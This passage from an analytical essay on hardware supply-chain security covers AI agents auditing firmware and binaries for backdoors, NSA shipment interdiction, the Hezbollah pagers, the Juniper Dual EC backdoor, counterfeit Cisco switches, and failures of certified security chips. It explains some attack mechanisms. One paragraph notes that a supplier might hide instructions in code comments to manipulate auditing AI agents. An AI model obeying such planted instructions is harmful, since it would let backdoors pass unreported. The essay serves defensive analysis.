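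Both electrical tests need clean units for comparison. Normal variation also limits the tests, because no two clean boards are exactly alike and their components age.

### Searching firmware for flaws and backdoors

Firmware is easier to inspect than hardware because copies of a file are identical. Once analysts have examined a version, attestation can show which machines have loaded it, so one examination can cover 100,000 servers.

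AI models have made the examination itself much faster. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to audit the root of trust, the chip or part of a chip that checks a machine's firmware at start-up and signs its attestation reports. A flaw there can undermine every other check, and nobody can patch a flaw in the unchangeable part. The agents receive the source code and a short description of what attackers can reach and what needs protecting. Some look for flaws, another tries to refute each finding, and another writes a test that reproduces the flaw in the developers' test environment.

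The developers of three open-source projects confirmed 64 of the findings as security flaws they hadn't known about. To estimate how much the agents miss, MacDonald and colleagues also tested them on 34 known flaws in Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips. Developers had fixed all of these after the models' training data ended, so the models could not simply remember them. The agents found 10 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. With Flash, the agents at first spotted 18 of the flaws, but the reviewing agent wrongly dismissed eight. Repeating the scan helps, because 16 of 25 issues found in five runs appeared in only one run.

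These are good results for unintended flaws, and the projects already use the system to check proposed changes. The results are weaker evidence about deliberate backdoors, because the developers wanted the agents to succeed and supplied everything the agents needed. MacDonald and colleagues also assume that the code contains nothing meant to manipulate the agents, such as instructions hidden in comments, but a compelled supplier has a strong reason to try such manipulation.

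Buyers often have only the compiled binary, not the source code. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could find backdoors under that constraint. They worked with Michał Kowalczyk, who is known for finding malicious code in Polish trains. They planted backdoors in compiled network software, such as web servers, and gave the agents standard tools for analysing machine code. An agent had to identify the backdoor and point to its location.

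The best AI models found backdoors in machine code in 49% of attempts, according to *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, a ranking by Quesma, the software company behind the test. One of them also reported backdoors in 17% of the clean programs, whereas a model that scored 46% raised no false alarms. A leading model from March 2025 scored only 21%, so progress has been quick. The ranking ends with models from early 2026, so current ones may well do better. But an intelligence service would presumably hide a backdoor more carefully than testers do. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (2025) makes the bolder claim, based on its own set of tasks, that agents can approach or match human experts at analysing firmware.

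Even a 50% chance of discovery may deter an attacker who expects to sell equipment for decades, but a single scan with those odds would be a poor safeguard for a critical update. Using several models, or running one several times, would raise the chance of discovery to the extent that the scans miss different things.

### How many units to inspect

The methods differ in what they require from the buyer, and this often decides whether it can use them at all.

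| Method | What the tester needs | Effect on the unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip imaging | True design files, a specialised laboratory, days to weeks | Destroys it | Look-alike cells and implants already in the design |
| Microscope or X-ray inspection of boards | A clean board or accurate drawings | None | Chips hidden under other parts |
| Power or impedance measurement | Clean units of the same model | None | Changes smaller than the normal variation |
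| Source code analysis | Source code, a description of the threats, proof that the device runs that code | None | Backdoors disguised as mistakes |
| Binary analysis | The firmware file and skilled analysts or AI agents | None | High miss rates without source code |

A buyer can't image the chips in every server, because it would have no servers left. It has to inspect a random sample and hope that the sample includes a tampered unit. Let *N* be the number of units, *k* the number of tampered ones and *n* the number inspected. Each tampered unit has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample, so it escapes with a probability of 1 − *n*/*N*. The probability that all of them escape is roughly this number multiplied by itself *k* times. If the inspection never misses an implant, the chance of finding at least one is therefore

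*P* ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*k*</sup>

For a buyer with 100,000 servers, the formula gives these results:

| Tampered servers | Servers inspected | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,000 | 26% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 26,000 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 95% |

Sampling works well against widespread tampering. If 1% of the servers contain an implant, a laboratory would probably find one by taking apart about 300. Sampling is nearly useless against an attacker who alters only ten servers, because the buyer would have to sacrifice more than a quarter of its servers to find one. Inspecting 26,000 servers at one week each would take a single laboratory team 500 years.

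Real inspections also miss some implants. If each inspection has an independent 50% chance of detecting an implant, 26,000 inspections give a 75% chance of finding at least one, and the buyer would need almost 52,000 for a 95% chance. But misses may not be independent. An attacker would probably fit the same implant in all ten servers, so a method that can't detect it in one won't detect it in the others. If there is a 50% chance that the method can't detect this type of implant at all, and it otherwise always does, 26,000 inspections give only about a 48% chance of finding one, and inspecting every server would raise that only to 50%.

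A buyer can improve these odds by narrowing the search. Suppose it has good reason to think an attacker would target the 2,000 servers that hold its most sensitive data. If all ten tampered servers are among them, inspecting 520 gives the same 95% chance as inspecting 26,000 at random from the whole fleet. The gain disappears if the tampered servers are elsewhere.

Testing can also begin with a cheap test that leaves the servers intact. If an electrical test detected half of all tampered servers and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, running it on all 100,000 servers would flag about 1,000 clean ones and, on average, five of the ten with an implant. The laboratory would then examine about 1,005 servers instead of 26,000. This is the strongest argument for the screening that Thummala and colleagues propose, provided that somebody can build such a test for equipment as complex as a server.

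### Implants present in every unit

If the implant is part of the design, every unit contains it, so testers need to examine only one, but recognising the implant is difficult. Comparisons do not help because all the boards have the same impedance, a model trained on their power consumption includes the implant's behaviour in its baseline, and the chip matches its design file.

To find an implant in a chip design, somebody has to read the design and notice a part with no legitimate purpose. Software can help by searching for circuits that ordinary operation hardly ever activates, but it needs access to the design, which the buyer of a finished server seldom gets. Researchers may also have overestimated this software because they tested it on small circuits. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, automatically added patterns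 resembling implants to designs of industrial size, which can have millions of connections. Representative machine-learning detectors failed to find them. The test cases were artificial and did not change what the circuits did for the user, though a dormant implant would not change that either.

An attacker who puts an implant in every unit risks its discovery by any customer with an excellent laboratory. Altering only ten servers avoids that risk, but those ten then differ from the rest, so a buyer can look for the implant by comparing units.

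## Insiders, interdiction and counterfeits

An attacker who wants to alter ten servers doesn't need the manufacturer's help, and may well prefer a brand that the buyer trusts. A vendor ban wouldn't prevent such an attack, because it would still allow that brand. Reports of several such attacks have appeared since 2014, with evidence ranging from a spy agency's own newsletter to a magazine story that the companies concerned deny.

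### Shipments that governments opened

The best account of interdiction comes from the NSA, which practised it. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010) is an article from an internal NSA newsletter that reached the press in 2014 through Edward Snowden, a former contractor who leaked the agency's files. According to the article, the agency and its partners intercept shipments of routers or servers on their way to a target and divert them to a secret location. Specialists open the boxes, install "beacon implants" that will later contact the agency, repack the equipment and send it on to the customer.

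After several months, one beacon called back from equipment that a Syrian telecoms company had ordered for its internet backbone. A mobile network also used this backbone, which the agency had not known. The single interception therefore gave the agency records of who called whom and from where, and a way into other mobile networks in the region.

The NSA's interdiction of hardware is well established, but how often it happened and by what technical means are much less clear. Schneier (2015), in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, says that photographs show NSA employees opening a Cisco box, and that Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama. However, the article's text does not name Cisco, and Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* notes that the document contained nothing about specific Cisco products or implant techniques. Dark Reading's *NSA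 Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers* also says it is unclear how often the NSA did this.

Excluding Chinese suppliers would not have made a buyer any safer from these interceptions, and replacing Chinese equipment with American equipment might have made the buyer more exposed. A Syrian ban on American suppliers would have helped only if the replacements had travelled by a route the NSA could not reach. Certification would not have helped, because a certificate covers the product as the maker built it. Attestation might have exposed a beacon in the firmware but probably not one in a separate chip, and the newsletter does not specify which kind the agency used.

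There is more recent evidence of AI servers being opened in transit. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers would divert to China (reprinted in Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching*, 2025). In one case from 2024, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones in the packaging and some inside the servers. The authorities do not always tell the company that owns the goods.

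Reuters relied on unnamed sources, so its report is weaker evidence than the newsletter. Two of the sources had direct knowledge of the tactic, and five others worked in the server supply chain. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative. But a US court filing supports part of the story, because it describes one alleged smuggler telling another to search carefully for trackers on servers built by Quanta.

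A tracker only reveals where a server is, and Reuters did not report that anyone had tampered with the servers' data or firmware. But anyone who can open a server to hide a tracker could also install a more harmful device. Neither a certificate nor an attestation report would reveal a battery-powered tracker that is not connected to the server's circuits. Physical inspection can find large devices, but an implant the size of a grain of rice would be much harder to find. Two Chinese resellers told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers, and another source had seen pictures of resellers removing trackers, some of them the size of a smartphone.

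### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks injured about 3,000 people and killed about 30, including two children, according to CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*. L'Orient Today's *How rigged devices and front companies sparked deadly explosions in Lebanon* puts the death toll at over 40.

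Two retired senior Mossad agents described the operation to CBS News. The agency learned that Hezbollah bought pagers from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. It set up front companies, one of them in Hungary, which obtained a licence to make pagers under the Gold Apollo brand. Mossad then made a larger model with explosives inside and advertised it with fake videos and customer reviews. It also hired the saleswoman Hezbollah usually dealt with, who did not know she was working for Mossad.

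The main facts are well established. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had approved the pager operation, according to an AFP report cited by L'Orient Today. Gold Apollo's founder told reporters that his company had not made the pagers, though they carried its brand, the German broadcaster DW reported. The finer details come from two masked agents, who had an interest in making their agency look capable.

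The attacker manufactured the devices itself rather than intercepting a genuine product, so this was not interdiction. Hezbollah would never knowingly have bought from Israel, so it had in effect a vendor ban, which Mossad evaded by using front companies. Asking Gold Apollo to confirm the order would not have helped, since the licence was real. To uncover this, someone would have had to investigate who owned the Hungarian company, and Mossad had prepared for that.

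A laboratory might have found the explosive by completely dismantling any one of the delivered pagers, because Mossad had rigged the whole batch. A certificate for one of Gold Apollo's own models would have been useless. Attestation would have missed the explosive because it was not in the firmware. Sealed boxes and guarded transport would not have helped, because Mossad rigged the pagers before packing them.

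### Unauthorised code at Juniper

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) showed through reverse engineering that unknown attackers had added two backdoors.

The first backdoor was a secret password that let anyone who knew it log in remotely as an administrator. It looked like code for formatting log messages, so a reviewer could easily have missed it. According to the blogger Bassill, it was present in releases from late 2012 to mid-2015, and a security company published the password within a day of Juniper's announcement.

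The second backdoor let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic in virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections between a company's sites. It used Dual EC, a generator of the random numbers from which a firewall makes its encryption keys. The generator works with two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*:

1. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It computes the point *sQ* and outputs most of that point's first coordinate as a random number.
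2. It also computes *sP*, and the first coordinate of that point becomes the next secret number.
3. Suppose somebody knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person sees an output, reconstructs *sQ* with a little guesswork, and multiplies it by *d*. The result is *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which gives the next secret number and therefore all later outputs.

Nobody can feasibly calculate *d* from *P* and *Q*, but someone who chooses *Q* can pick one for which they know *d*. The attackers replaced the *Q* in ScreenOS with a different one. A firewall sends some of its random numbers unencrypted when it sets up a VPN connection, so an eavesdropper who knew *d* could use them to work out the keys. The only visible change in the source code would have been one long, random-looking number in place of another.

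The evidence for this case is strong because Juniper admitted it and outside researchers confirmed it. The main uncertainty is who did it, since the attackers may have been insiders or outsiders who broke into Juniper's systems. PCrisk's *New Investigations Shed Light on the Juniper Attacks* quotes Juniper's statement that it had found the code in an internal review and had received no reports of anyone exploiting it. But eavesdropping through the second backdoor would leave no trace on the firewall, so the absence of reports is only weak evidence that nobody used it.

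No Western government would have banned Juniper for its nationality. Attestation would have accepted the software because it was an official release. An independent review of the source code might have found the backdoors. Juniper's own review did, but only after they had been in place for about three years.

### Two Supermicro stories

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military agents had added tiny spy chips to server boards at factories in China working as subcontractors for Supermicro, an American server maker. The magazine said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro firmly denied the report. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their denials, and Supermicro later announced that an outside investigator had found no malicious hardware on its boards. Bloomberg stood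 by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021.

Nobody has publicly produced one of these boards, so the story remains unproven. The method is plausible, because researchers have hidden extra chips on boards where ordinary inspection misses them. A ban on Chinese-owned suppliers would not have covered Supermicro, but a rule based on place of production would have. If the story is true, it is the only case here that favours such a rule.

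In an unrelated case in 2026, the US Justice Department charged Supermicro co-founder and board member Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Prosecutors allege that they used a company in Southeast Asia as a front to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Sun pleaded guilty in October (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself of wrongdoing (Fortune 2026).

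These charges concern export controls, and nobody alleges that the men altered a working server. According to the indictment, however, senior people used false documents to get enormous orders past the company's compliance staff, and a logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes. An insider with that much influence over orders and routes could also send a chosen customer's servers through a warehouse where an accomplice could tamper with them.

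To deceive inspectors, the conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them. An inspector who relied on labels could have counted every replica as genuine. Switching a few on, or testing whether they could produce a cryptographic signature, would have exposed the deception.

### Counterfeit Cisco switches

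Counterfeiters normally want money, not secrets, but their altered equipment ends up in networks whose owners believe they bought from an approved supplier. In 2019 an IT company found that some of its Cisco switches, which connect computers within a network, had stopped working after a software update. They turned out to be fakes. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich 2020), a report for the security company F-Secure, compares two of them with a genuine switch.

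The counterfeiters had to get past a security processor that checks the switch's software at start-up. On one switch, they attached a small circuit to the underside of a board. It intercepted signals from a memory chip and replaced a few bytes after the processor had begun loading its own software, which made the processor accept altered start-up code. The circuit exploited a previously unknown flaw that genuine switches also had. The other counterfeit had a redesigned board with the same function built in. Its makers had either obtained Cisco's design files or put great effort into copying the board.

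Janushkevich concluded "with a reasonable level of confidence" that neither switch had a backdoor. The changes only bypassed authenticity checks, but they made the switches easier for a later attacker to compromise.

The main software file on the first switch had the same hash as Cisco's original, because the altered start-up code changed the software in memory after loading it. A check that measured only the stored file would therefore have passed a tampered device. Cisco's software also tested whether it was running on genuine hardware, but the counterfeiters had disabled that test. It worked again only because the update overwrote part of their modification.

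Counterfeit Cisco devices have ended up in classified military systems and in platforms that support American fighter jets, according to the Justice Department's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024). The seller, Onur Aksoy, ran at least 19 companies and about 25 shops on Amazon and eBay. He imported tens of thousands of devices from China and Hong Kong. Most were older Cisco products that counterfeiters had modified to pass for newer, more expensive ones, using fake labels and packaging and extra components to defeat Cisco's checks. Aksoy kept going even though customs officers seized about 180 shipments over eight years and Cisco sent him seven warning letters.

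Aksoy pleaded guilty, so the facts are hardly in dispute. The US military had bought an American brand, so a ban on Chinese companies would not have changed its choice. A rule on place of production would formally have covered the modified devices, but a seller who forges Cisco's labels will also lie about where he got the goods. Buying only from Cisco's authorised distributors would have been a better safeguard.

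The table shows how well each measure would probably have worked. "Custody controls" are rules on who may handle equipment or code, and under what supervision.

| Case | Vendor ban | Certification | Attestation | Custody controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA interceptions | No, unless the new supplier's goods took a safer route | No | Only if the beacon changed measured firmware | Perhaps, with a hidden destination or seals that are hard to copy |
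| Trackers in AI servers | No | No | No | Yes for larger trackers, through inspection on arrival |
| Pagers | No, because front companies hid the maker | Only if a laboratory took apart a delivered pager | No | No |
| Juniper backdoors | No | Unlikely, without a very careful code review | No | Perhaps, through control of code changes |
| Supermicro implants (unproven) | Only a rule on place of production | Only if a laboratory examined an altered board | Not reliably | Perhaps, through supervision at the factory |
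| Counterfeit switches | No | No | In part, if a separate computer ran the check | Yes, through authorised distributors and checks on arrival |

### How custody controls work

Tamper-evident packaging is meant to show the buyer whether somebody has opened the box. An ordinary factory seal does this poorly. According to Network Computing's *NSA Allegedly Installs Backdoors On US Network Devices*, the journalist Glenn Greenwald wrote that the NSA put a factory seal on equipment it had altered. Aksoy's suppliers forged Cisco's packaging well enough to supply hospitals and the military. A seal with a random pattern is much harder to copy. For example, the supplier can cover a screw with glitter varnish, photograph it and send the picture to the buyer separately. The buyer then compares the pattern with the picture before opening the server. Checking one machine takes a few minutes, so checking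 100,000 would be a great deal of work.

With escorted shipping, guards stay with the equipment from the factory to the data centre. They can deter a thief or a bribed driver but can't refuse a customs officer or an agent with a warrant. They can at least report any inspection, so the buyer knows which servers to examine.

Undisclosed shipping hides the customer's identity from anyone who might intercept the goods. Schneier reported in 2015 that Cisco was sending equipment to false addresses for this purpose. The method suits a few routers better than an AI data centre, because a delivery of several thousand racks is hard to disguise. A buyer who needs only a little equipment can also pick it at random from a shop's stock, so that an attacker can't know in advance which boxes the buyer will take. But this raises the risk of buying a counterfeit, which the military needed to reduce in Aksoy's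 case.

Checking a server's component certificate on arrival would expose swapped stickers, at least where the parts have their own secret keys. The buyer should run the check from its own computer, because a device's test of itself can be bypassed, as it was in the fake Cisco switches. The most sensitive servers also need a physical inspection for added circuits.

Two-person control means nobody can carry out a sensitive task alone. A second engineer has to read and approve each change to the firmware, two employees have to unlock the signing key together, and a technician never opens a server without a colleague present. An attacker has to recruit two people instead of one, or steal two accounts. Two-person control fails if the second person approves everything without looking, or if the two are working together, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

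Staff vetting covers an employee's identity, criminal record, debts and foreign connections. It can keep out some spies and people who are easy to blackmail, and employers can repeat it in case someone's circumstances change. It does little against a person with a good record and a new motive. Vetting Gold Apollo's saleswoman would have revealed nothing, because she believed she was selling ordinary pagers.

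None of these controls protects a buyer if the supplier is compelled to compromise its own products, because it packs the boxes, issues the component certificates and employs both of the people who approve an update.

### Scale and repetition

Supporters of vendor bans can fairly reply that most of these attacks took a lot of work and reached few targets, whereas a compelled supplier can alter every machine it supports with one update. The NSA had to intercept, open and repack each shipment by hand. At half a working day per server, a team would need about 200 years to alter 100,000 servers. Mossad sold Hezbollah about 16,000 walkie-talkies and 5,000 pagers, and began work on the walkie-talkies more than ten years before it used them. It set the pagers off when it did because there were signs that Hezbollah had become suspicious.

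Discovery also hurts these attackers more than it hurts those who can give a supplier orders. "We can't use the pagers again because we already did that," one of the former agents told CBS News, although he added that Mossad had moved on to something else. A buyer who discovers interdiction can change its carrier and inspect what it has already received. If it discovers instead that its supplier is under orders, it may depend on that supplier for the fix, and may have to replace all its equipment to remove the threat.

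The Juniper case is a problem for this reply. Whoever changed ScreenOS reached every customer who installed an affected release, with very little extra effort per firewall. An attacker who gets into an approved supplier's source code can therefore reach as many devices as a compelled supplier can. But unlike a compelled supplier, Juniper was on its customers' side. When it found the backdoors, it announced them and released clean software, and the attackers lost access to every firewall whose owner installed it. A compelled supplier could make the same announcement and put a new backdoor in the replacement software.

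The reply is also weaker for attackers who don't need scale. A state that wants to shut down another country's mobile networks in a war needs to reach thousands of devices at once, and a compelled supplier is by far the best way to do it. A spy who wants one organisation's secrets may need only a handful of servers, and the Syrian case shows how much a single shipment can yield. A ban therefore protects a country against mass disruption better than it protects a single valuable target against espionage.

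## False reassurance from certificates and from bans

A certificate or ban that covers only some attacks can still be worth having if the buyer knows which attacks it leaves out. A buyer who doesn't know may stop guarding against them. False reassurance is confidence that exceeds the evidence and leads the buyer to drop other precautions. Overconfidence does little harm if the buyer still monitors its servers, but a buyer who stops monitoring them makes them less safe.

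### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose a buyer believes that 5% of the servers on offer contain an implant, and a test finds 30% of implants without ever raising a false alarm. Out of 1,000 servers, 50 would have an implant and the test would find 15 of them. The other 985 would pass, including 35 with an implant, so a server that passes still has a 3.6% chance of containing one. If *p* is the chance before the test and *d* is the detection rate, the chance after a clean result is

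*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

| Detection rate | Servers that pass, out of 1,000 | Of these, with an implant | Chance of an implant after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 985 | 35 | 3.6% |
| 50% | 975 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 90% | 955 | 5 | 0.5% |

The laboratory would report "no implant found" in all three cases, although the first test removes less than a third of the risk and the last removes about nine-tenths.

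A weak test can leave a buyer worse off than no test if it leads the buyer to drop a better precaution. Suppose that monitoring the network would stop half of all implants from doing harm, leaving 25 harmful implants in the 1,000 servers. A buyer who dropped the monitoring and relied on the 30% test would have 35. The 90% test would leave only five, so replacing the monitoring with that test would be an improvement.

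The detection rate is also an average over different attackers. Suppose 40 of the 50 implants are crude and an intelligence service made the other ten. If the test finds 90% of the crude ones and none of the others, it finds 36 of the 50, or 72%, and a clean result lowers the overall chance of an implant to about 1.5%. But the chance of an implant from the intelligence service stays at about 1%, so a buyer who was mainly worried about that service has learned almost nothing.

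These figures are invented, but a buyer with a real certificate would struggle to find better ones because an evaluation assurance level does not include a detection rate for implants. The buyer has to guess the rate, and it is tempting to guess high when a national authority has signed the certificate.

### Flaws in certified chips

The best-known failures of certification involve accidental flaws in security chips. These should be easy cases because the chips are small, their makers cooperate, and nobody is trying to hide anything from the evaluators.

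The German company Infineon makes security chips and the software library that generates their RSA keys. The public half of an RSA key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and the key is safe only if nobody can recover the primes from that product. Infineon used a shortcut to find primes quickly on slow chips, but the shortcut gave the primes a structure that made them much easier to recover. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) revealed this flaw, known as ROCA, and estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of devices. Breaking a key of the common 2,048-bit length would take one processor core up to 100 years, but 1,000 cores would need about five weeks at most.

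CRoCS, the Czech research group that discovered the flaw, dates the earliest affected chips to 2012 in its *Public disclosure*, so the flaw went unnoticed for about five years. The smart-card chip and its firmware had a Common Criteria certificate at level 5+, and the version for computers had one at level 4+. In *ROCA*, Schubert (2017) argues that the evaluators checked whether Infineon had implemented its method securely but never whether the method was sound. His explanation is plausible but unproven, because he worked for the security company RSA and was defending a fellow supplier, and the certificate he read may not have been for the affected chip.

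Estonia had used the chips in more than 750,000 national identity cards, according to *When RSA Fails* (2025). Its government learned of the flaw only in early September 2017, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of all Common Criteria certificates, traced how the warnings had failed. An incident memo sent to every EU member state in June named two certified products and the company that had integrated them, but not Infineon. More than 100 other certificates referred to the chips inside those two products, but Estonia's did not, because its cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty library. The certificates contained useful clues, but not enough to identify every affected product.

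A certificate can also miss a flaw that falls within its scope. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a component that stores a computer's keys and can sign its attestation reports. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) showed that the time two TPMs took to produce a signature varied slightly with a secret number, and that an attacker could use these differences to recover the signing key. One was a chip from STMicroelectronics with a certificate at level 4+. The other was Intel's TPM, which runs as firmware in the chips that accompany its processors. The researchers recovered the key from Intel's TPM in less than two minutes, and also recovered a key from a VPN server across a local network.

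The protection profile for TPMs explicitly requires resistance to timing attacks, so the flaw in the STMicroelectronics chip was in scope and the evaluation missed it. Intel told the researchers that its TPM contained an outdated version of its cryptographic library. It is unclear how long either flaw had existed, though Intel's could not have been more than about six years old, because Intel introduced the TPM with its Haswell processors in 2013. STMicroelectronics had a corrected chip ready four months after the researchers reported the problem, and Intel issued a patch after nine months.

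EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the security laboratory NinjaLab published in September 2024, lasted much longer. It was another timing flaw in an Infineon library, which an attacker can observe in a chip's electromagnetic emissions. According to *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025), the attacker has to open the device, record it for a few minutes, and then spend between an hour and a day on calculations. The attack also takes expensive equipment and skill, so it poses little risk to most owners of an affected device.

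Roche counted about 80 certifications of Infineon's chips over 14 years, with vulnerability analysis at the highest Common Criteria level, which is meant to cover attackers who measure a chip physically. Infineon had included a countermeasure, but it was too weak. If each of 80 evaluations had had an independent 30% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all of them missing it would have been less than one in a trillion. The evaluations were evidently far from independent. They covered related chips and presumably used similar methods, and many were probably renewals that focused on changes.

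The BSI certified three Infineon TPMs with corrected software that October. Its certificate for firmware version 15.24 of the SLB9672 is valid until October 2029 (BSI, 2024). The German consultancy Secorvo (2024) reported that in November most makers of other possibly affected products had still not said publicly whether their products were vulnerable. The BSI said in heise online's *EUCLEAK* that manufacturers that use certified chips inform their own customers where necessary. A data-centre operator several steps down the supply chain therefore depends on every company in between to pass on the warning.

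### The 2025 attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that keep a customer's data encrypted in memory while a program is using it. Attestation shows the customer that the protection is switched on. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell confidential computing as a way to run sensitive work, including AI models, on somebody else's servers without having to trust the owner.

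In autumn 2025 academic researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that placed a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory. TEE.fail, the most serious for AI servers, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from current Intel and AMD processors. With such a key, an attacker can forge a report that the server is in its protected mode. The researchers showed that this also undermined Nvidia's attestation, which relies on a trustworthy processor in the same server, so a customer could believe that an AI job was protected when it was not.

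The weakness had been in the products for several years. The makers had chosen a fast form of memory encryption that always produces the same encrypted text from the same data at the same address, and researchers had already warned that this could leak information. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

That answer is technically correct, but the people with the best physical access to a rented server are the operator's own staff, and a customer may have chosen confidential computing because it didn't want to trust them. Someone who intercepts a server in transit could also fit such a device. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider the same features as a way for states to check each other's use of AI chips. They warn of "severe security challenges", including untrusted suppliers,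 and write that insecure chips may need to be replaced.

### Why evaluations miss flaws

Limits on what evaluators examine also affect how known vulnerabilities are handled. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 reports on small updates to certified products that had known vulnerabilities. Several reports described a vulnerability as outside the scope of the evaluation and gave the reasoning in a document that the public cannot see. In another case, the vulnerable feature stayed in the product, and the manual was changed so that users would leave it switched off. Such decisions may be reasonable, but a buyer who only checks that the certificate is still valid will not know about them.

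Certificates also become outdated. Of the vulnerabilities that Janovsky and colleagues matched to certified products, 59% became public after the certification date. This is partly unavoidable, since evaluators can't test for attacks that nobody has invented. The other 41% were already public, and the cases where a certified product still had them are harder to excuse. One maker took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were public before the product was certified.

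Laboratories also have an incentive to be lenient. Their customer is normally the developer, who wants a certificate quickly and can take its next product elsewhere if a laboratory is unusually strict. The buyer, who would benefit from strictness, is not a party to the contract. The certification body's review limits how lenient a laboratory can be. There is no public evidence that evaluators missed ROCA, TPM-FAIL or EUCLEAK because they were lenient, and all three flaws were subtle enough for honest and competent evaluators to miss. It would still be better if buyers or the certification body chose the laboratory and developers paid for evaluations through a common fund.

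Certification bodies claim less than buyers often assume. A BSI certificate of September 2024, reproduced in the public database sec-certs (2024), states that it is "not an endorsement" of the product and gives no warranty.

### Whether certification still raises the standard

Defenders of certification can reply that a few famous failures show little about thousands of certified products. Researchers also have more reason to attack a security chip that governments rely on than an obscure one. The relevant question is whether stricter evaluation improves products on average.

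The best evidence on this comes from Janovsky and colleagues, who found that products evaluated more strictly tend to have less severe flaws but hardly fewer of them. They matched certificates with the main American database of vulnerabilities and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are negative if products under stricter requirements tend to have fewer or milder flaws. The correlations were almost zero for the number of flaws. For average severity, they were −0.28 for the overall assurance level and between −0.24 and −0.35 for six individual requirements, including independent testing and vulnerability analysis.

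This moderately supports the reply. The correlations don't show that evaluation caused the difference, because developers who apply for high levels may be more careful anyway or may make simpler products. The study also compares certified products with one another, not with uncertified ones. Janovsky and colleagues found much the same types of weakness in certified products as other researchers had found in open-source projects. They had to leave out smart cards because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database, so the study provides little evidence about the kind of chip that ROCA and EUCLEAK affected.

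Even if certification reduces severe accidents, that is weak evidence that it protects against deliberate tampering. EUCLEAK survived 14 years of evaluations, and a similar flaw planted deliberately could have survived them too, though there is no sign that EUCLEAK was deliberate.

### Salt Typhoon and permitted vendors

A ban can mislead in the same way if a buyer assumes that anything not from a banned supplier is safe. The clearest example is Salt Typhoon, one of the Chinese hacking campaigns that US agencies cited for the router listing. In 2024 American officials disclosed that the hackers had broken into several large US carriers, including AT&T and Verizon. The hackers collected records of who had called whom and reached systems that the carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

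The United States had by then restricted Huawei and ZTE for years, and the largest carriers had never depended much on either. In August 2025 the NSA and allied agencies published a list of the flaws the hackers had exploited, which were in products from three American companies, Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. The flaws were publicly known and had fixes, in one Cisco case since 2018, and the agencies had not seen the hackers use any previously unknown flaws. Cisco's investigators found that in most cases they examined, the hackers had got in with stolen login details.

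China therefore obtained what many people had feared it would get through Huawei, without needing a Chinese supplier. A supporter of bans can fairly answer that nobody claimed a ban would stop ordinary hacking, and that the hacking might have been even easier if Huawei had been running the networks. Certification would not have helped much either, because the carriers needed to install old security fixes and protect their passwords, and neither a certificate nor a ban does that.

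### Whether bans displace other checks

Salt Typhoon shows that a ban leaves a large risk in place. It does not show that the American bans made the carriers careless, because operators in countries without bans also leave old routers unpatched. No published study appears to measure whether buyers check permitted suppliers less thoroughly after a ban. A study could compare how quickly operators install security fixes before and after a ban, using operators that the ban did not affect as a control group.

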